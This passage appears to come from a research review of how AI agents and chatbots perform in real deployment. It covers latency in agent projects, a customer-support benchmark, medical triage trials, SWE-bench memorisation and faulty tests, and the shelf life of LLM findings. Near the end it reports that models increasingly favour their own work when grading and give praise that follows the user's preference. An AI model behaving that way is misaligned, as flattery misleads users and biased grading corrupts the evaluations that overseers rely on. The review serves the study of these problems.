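Of 27 teams that responded, 4 (14.8%) called latency a critical obstacle that they had to solve before deployment, and 16 (59.3%) called it a marginal issue. With so few teams, the true share with a critical problem could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 32%.

Many teams can wait because their agents do not have to respond in real time. This was true in 15 of the 20 cases covered in the interviews, and some agents handled requests in hourly or overnight batches. Several teams pointed out that an agent that takes five minutes is still more than ten times as fast as a colleague who has other work to do.

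For the two teams that built voice agents, by contrast, latency was the biggest challenge because they had to match the speed of human conversation. The pause needed to detect the end of a question can use up the available time before the model starts. One team in the study avoided most of the wait by preparing actions in advance for common types of request. Its system finds the closest match and carries out the stored action without any new reasoning, so the method works only for requests that someone has anticipated.

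The 14.8% is a share of teams that had already chosen a job and got an agent working, so it does not measure the share of jobs in which speed matters. A product that was too slow to launch would not be counted. Systems still in development had a similar spread of latency problems, which is some evidence that leaving out such products made little difference. But teams could also have ruled out jobs that need fast answers before they started development. Developers who know that a model needs ten seconds to answer are unlikely to start building a live interpreter with it.

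Pan and colleagues suspect that the tolerance for delay reflects the many background tasks and internal users. Most likely, teams mostly chose work that could wait, and the voice products show what happens when the work can't wait. A survey of abandoned projects, or of ideas that teams rejected because of speed, would test this directly. The sample also leans towards the researchers' professional networks and people who attend events about agents.

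The same caution applies to errors, because the performance of agents that stop every few steps for an expert's approval is weak evidence of how the same models would do alone.

### Customers who are waiting

Customer support by text needs faster replies than overnight paperwork, but not as fast as a phone call. *CirrusBench* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from real support tickets at a cloud computing company, with 1,500 tasks that need no tools and 425 that do. The model being tested works through each ticket, and a second model checks whether each reply covers the key points of the reply that solved the customer's problem. This check may mark down a different solution that would also have worked.

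They measure latency as the number of tokens a model writes per reply. The last column converts this to time at 50 tokens per second, leaving out network delays and the time to read the prompt. The figures are for tickets that need no tools.

| Model | Tickets fully resolved | Tokens per reply | Seconds at 50 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23.8% | 2,234 | 45 |
| GPT-5-mini | 22.1% | 1,450 | 29 |
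| Qwen3-235B, standard version | 19.0% | 594 | 12 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 13.3% | 1,041 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 7.0% | 251 | 5 |

GPT-5 resolved the most tickets but would take about nine times as long as GPT-4o to write each reply. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B wrote more than the non-reasoning version but resolved fewer tickets. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones should do better.

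GPT-5 resolved 23.8% of the tickets on single attempts and 35.2% at least once in two attempts. It must therefore have resolved only about 12% both times (2 × 23.8 − 35.2), so about half the time that it resolved a ticket, it failed on the other attempt. It also did much worse on longer cases, resolving 45.8% of tickets with one key decision and 5.3% of those with five or more.

There is much less evidence about how customers react. Yu and colleagues give one transcript, in which a customer demands a faster response and gets more and more annoyed. The replies were also stiff and scripted, so the wait was only part of the problem. The benchmark doesn't record how long customers waited or how satisfied they were, so it can't show how many seconds people will tolerate.

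A quick reply can also make the conversation longer. The models did worst when the right response was to request more information from the customer, because they tended to propose a solution too early. A customer who gets the wrong fix after five seconds still has to try it, report that it failed and wait for another reply.

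## Medical advice and software tasks: when test scores do not carry over to use

Someone with a sudden, severe headache may not have time to ask again after a wrong answer, as a customer usually can after a wrong fix, and a chatbot can only work with the symptoms that person mentions. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Oxford that tested whether chatbots help people judge what is wrong and where to go for care. The models did well on their own, but people who used them did no better than people who didn't.

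### The Oxford trial

The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in Britain between August and October 2024 and gave each up to two of ten written scenarios. These included bleeding around the brain, gallstones, pneumonia and a common cold. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

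Three groups each used a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Share of responses | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
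| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition comes up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than the people with chatbots, which implies that at most about 48% of the control group named one. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right level of care. Overall, 43% of these choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

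Some of the loss happened because users left out information. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) attributes about half of the mistakes to user error, but this figure seems to come from only 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message was incomplete, and in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later.

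Participants also often left relevant conditions out of their final answers after the chatbot had suggested them. On average, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, but participants' final answers included one at least 34 percentage points less often. The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants named 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

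The models also made mistakes of their own. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap between models and people. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, so a model that listed several had more chances to be right than a participant who listed one. This doesn't affect the comparison with the control group, whose answers the researchers scored the same way.

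### Newer systems that ask the questions

The three models date from 2024. By the time the trial was published in February 2026, ChatGPT was running on GPT-5.2, according to Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that current models answer health questions much better than the one in the trial. That is very likely true, but the 2024 models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the whole scenario, so better medical knowledge alone could not have closed most of the gap.

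A model can close part of this gap by interviewing the patient. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, randomly assigned 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app to one of five chatbots built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The users described their own symptoms rather than a written scenario. One chatbot let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer products do, and the other four asked follow-up questions. Those four had 28% higher accuracy on average than the user-led one. It made no significant difference whether they followed the standard list of questions that medical students learn or chose their own.

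The researchers, most of them at Google, also compared the chatbots with doctors on 517 conversations in which the user later reported a diagnosis from a health professional. For each conversation, the chatbot and the doctor each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Cases where only the chatbot's list contained the right diagnosis were about 2.6 times as common as cases where only the doctor's did. However, the doctors only read the transcripts and could not ask their own questions.

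This is good evidence that interviewing fixes the first problem in the Oxford trial, that the model gets too little information. It offers little evidence about the second, because Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses, not what the user concluded from it. They also had no comparison group without AI.

Another Google trial, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), measured how well a chatbot prepared people for a doctor's appointment. In it, 802 American adults used either an ordinary chatbot or one that followed a set procedure, gathering the patient's history and drawing up questions for the doctor. Both chatbots used the same model. Patients rated the structured version higher, and so did clinicians who didn't know which version they were rating. But the two sets of ratings were not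 significantly correlated, so a patient's satisfaction is a poor substitute for an expert's opinion. The trial did not measure whether the appointments went better.

Language models most clearly improved users' own final answers when the users had some medical training. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 34 students with access to a language model gave the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for 34 students without one. In a case of rare blood vessel inflammation, 85.3% of the students with a model and none of those without one gave the correct diagnosis. Students may be better than the public at choosing between a model's suggestions. The cases were also more obscure than the everyday conditions in the Oxford trial, where a web search may have been enough.

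### Complete questions and cooperative users

A synthetic benchmark uses questions, users or an environment made up for the test rather than taken from real use. Even the Oxford scenarios were synthetic, since the participants were not ill. Made-up cases are cheap and easy to repeat, and they are the only ethical way to test some emergencies.

Such tests can overstate reliability by pausing the clock while the model thinks, not penalising wrong guesses or counting only single attempts. They can also overstate it because an exam question contains every fact needed for the answer, already selected by someone else. Bean and colleagues picked 236 questions on the same ten conditions from MedQA, a widely used set of medical exam questions. The models mostly scored above the 60% pass mark. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the exam questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of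 the people who used it got the matching scenario right.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) shows newer models doing well under similar conditions. The researchers wrote 112 descriptions of psychiatric problems, and 50 clinicians rated their urgency. The chatbots recognised most but not all emergencies from one complete message, and they often recommended more urgent care than milder cases needed. The researchers warn that these results don't establish that chatbots are safe in real conversations, where a chatbot has to notice what the user hasn't mentioned.

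Developers often try to make tests more realistic by having a second model play the user. Models write the follow-up questions in HalluHard and play the airline customers in τ-bench. Bean and colleagues tested this method by repeating their trial with GPT-4o as the patient. They told it to use simple language and pretend to have no medical knowledge.

| Correct answers | Simulated patients | Real people |
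|---|---|---|
| Relevant condition | 60.7% | under 34.5% |
| Level of care | 57.3% | under 44.2% |

If simulated users always outscored real people by the same margin, a developer could correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. But the simulation also failed to predict which scenarios people would find difficult. For naming conditions, the simulated and real scores were unrelated. The simulated patients also varied much less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one.

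### Software problems that models have already seen

For a long time, SWE-bench Verified was the main test of whether models can repair software. It has 500 problems from public Python projects. The model receives a description of a real bug and the project's code, and it passes if its repair satisfies automatic tests that it is not shown. The bugs and their repairs were on the web for years before most current models were trained.

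In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) looked for signs of memorisation by giving models only the description of a bug and asking which file contained the bug. A programmer who couldn't see the project would usually have to guess. The best model named the right file for 76% of the SWE-bench problems but for at most 53% of similar problems from projects outside the benchmark. Some of that difference may come from general familiarity with famous projects, which feature heavily in training data.

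OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports more direct evidence. The company prompted leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to output what they had memorized about the problems. In some cases, each model could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the task. A model that has memorized the fix can pass without being able to fix a similar bug in a company's private code, which was not in its training data. OpenAI therefore stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended that other developers do the same.

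### Code that passes but that nobody would accept

A repair can also be new and pass every test but still be unusable. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 repairs by AI agents as if deciding whether to add them to the project. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed the automatic tests. They objected to poor code quality, changes that broke other parts of the program, and repairs that did not fix the bug.

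Maintainers also disagree about repairs written by people. The same reviewers accepted only 68% of the original human repairs, even though the projects had adopted all of them. METR corrected for this by dividing the agents' acceptance rates by 68%, which raises them. An acceptance rate of 34%, for example, would become 50%.

The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can revise the code after a reviewer's comments, so METR doesn't interpret the result as a limit on what the models can do. The agents also date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and those of late 2026 should produce more acceptable code. The study is better evidence of the limits of automatic tests, which check what a program does in certain situations but not whether the next programmer can understand it.

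In an earlier METR study, from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of 18 tasks from two large software projects, but none of the passing work that the researchers reviewed was ready to use. They estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes on average to finish each piece, much less than doing the task from the beginning would take. A programmer who reviews the code can therefore save time even when the test score overstates how much of the work is finished.

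### Correct answers marked wrong

SWE-bench Verified also made models look worse than they were. OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of 138 problems that its model o3 often failed. The engineers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the problems (about 82). Some tests required a detail that was missing from the description, such as a particular name for a new function. Others checked for features that were not in the description.

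If none of the 82 faulty problems could be passed fairly, the highest fair score on the whole benchmark would be about 84%. The best models had reached about 81%, so little room was left to measure progress. A model that had memorized the original repair could also pass a faulty problem that a better programmer would fail.

Answer keys for expert questions can be wrong too. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. The model got the right final answer to 49, including several that the graders had first marked wrong, where it had found errors in the human solutions.

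A few wrong keys matter more as models improve. Suppose a share *w* of the keys is wrong and a model with true accuracy *a* never happens to match a wrong key:

measured accuracy = *a* × (1 − *w*)

If 5% of a test's answer keys are wrong, a model that is right 70% of the time scores 66.5%, and its apparent error rate rises from 30% to 33.5%. A model that is right 98% of the time scores 93.1%, so its apparent error rate more than triples, from 2% to 6.9%. Anyone who relies on a very low error rate therefore has to check the answers marked wrong by hand.

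In medicine, the form of the answer can cause failures. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's health product on 60 written cases, using four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department. It reported that the product recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) re-examined that result with other models and several ways of asking. With the original prompts, six leading models understated the urgency in 17% of the emergency cases examined. In one experiment, three models chose the emergency option no more than 24% of the time when they had to pick from a list, but recommended the emergency department when they could answer in their own words. In another, the failures disappeared when models had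 to pick from a list. The free answers are probably closer to real use, because chatbot users read sentences rather than the letters of multiple-choice options.

All the failures with the original prompts were on one description of an asthma attack. The answer key classed it as an emergency, while the models recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The patient could speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler, and a clinician who checked the case did not think the emergency department was the only defensible answer. The re-examination shows that the 52% is a poor estimate of how often chatbots in general miss emergencies, but it doesn't prove that ChatGPT Health is safe, because it mostly tested other models.

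### Studies of models that have been replaced

Published results can also be out of date. In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) examined 1,845 publications since 2023, many of them in medicine, that compared or tested language models. The newest model in each was a median of 474 days old at publication.

| Year | Median age of the newest model tested | Published after a successor model came out |
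|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 246 days | 68.9% |
| 2024 | 482 days | 90.4% |
| 2025 | 557 days | 91.9% |
| 2026, to 28 November | 531 days | 97.0% |

Slow peer review explains only part of the delay. For journal articles with known dates, the median model was 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and the article appeared a median of 137 days later. Papers that researchers posted online without waiting for a journal used newer models, with a median age of 218 days.

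*The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) cites a journal article from April 2026 that concluded that doctoral students outperform generative AI on some kinds of exam question. The article tested only GPT-4o, which was almost two years old by then. The Oxford trial has the same weakness, since GPT-4o was 21 months old when the trial was published.

Sometimes nobody can repeat an experiment because the developer has withdrawn the model it used. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) classifies a paper as rapidly outdated if the developer withdraws the model within two years of publication. Open models avoid this problem because researchers can keep their own copies.

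A newer model is not always better at a given task, so an older model's age doesn't show that a finding about it is out of date. Someone has to repeat the test on the newer model to learn whether the finding still holds.

### Fifty findings tested again

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, did this for 50 widely cited findings about language models. They repeated each experiment on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026 and fitted a trend to the results. They then calculated how much of the original effect was left:

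remaining effect = size of the effect in September 2026 / size in the original paper

They called a finding expired if a fifth of the effect or less remained.

| Result | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, overlooking facts in the middle of a long text, inventing references |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Inventing names of software packages, hallucinating about specialised subjects |
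| Persisted | 8 (16%) | Mostly matters of preference and judgement |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Models favouring their own work when they grade, giving praise that follows the user's preference |

The original 2023 study of invented references found that 55% of the works ChatGPT cited did not exist. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented any. But a finding counts as "expired" once the effect falls below a fifth of its original size, which here is 11%, so about one reference in nine could still be fake. The effect can also remain strong in some individual models after the overall trend has fallen below that threshold.

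The improvement may be somewhat smaller in ordinary use. Queen and Zou chose widely cited findings, and developers are most likely to fix well-known failures. They also reused the original papers' set-ups, and newer models may have seen the best-known questions in training. A model can learn how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry" without getting better at counting letters. These problems could affect individual results, but they are unlikely to explain why 39 of the 50 effects shrank so much.

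Errors from older models also remain in the literature after newer models stop making them. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and estimated that papers from 2025 alone contain at least 146,932 invented ones. Many of the researchers who wrote those papers would have used models from 2024 or early 2025, or cheaper models than the leading ones, so the two results are compatible. Anyone who searches the literature will keep finding the invented references for years.

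One of the effects that grew, a model's bias towards its own answers, can distort test scores. Many benchmarks now use a language model to grade answers, and a grader with this bias will overrate its own answers and perhaps those of similar models. Using a grader from another developer, or having people check a sample, reduces that risk.

Findings about people are harder to update than findings about models. A program can send old prompts to 20 new models in a day, but the Oxford trial needed almost 1,300 volunteers. But Bean and colleagues paid each participant only £2.25, or about £2,900 in total, so paying participants is no great obstacle to repeating the trial with current chatbots.
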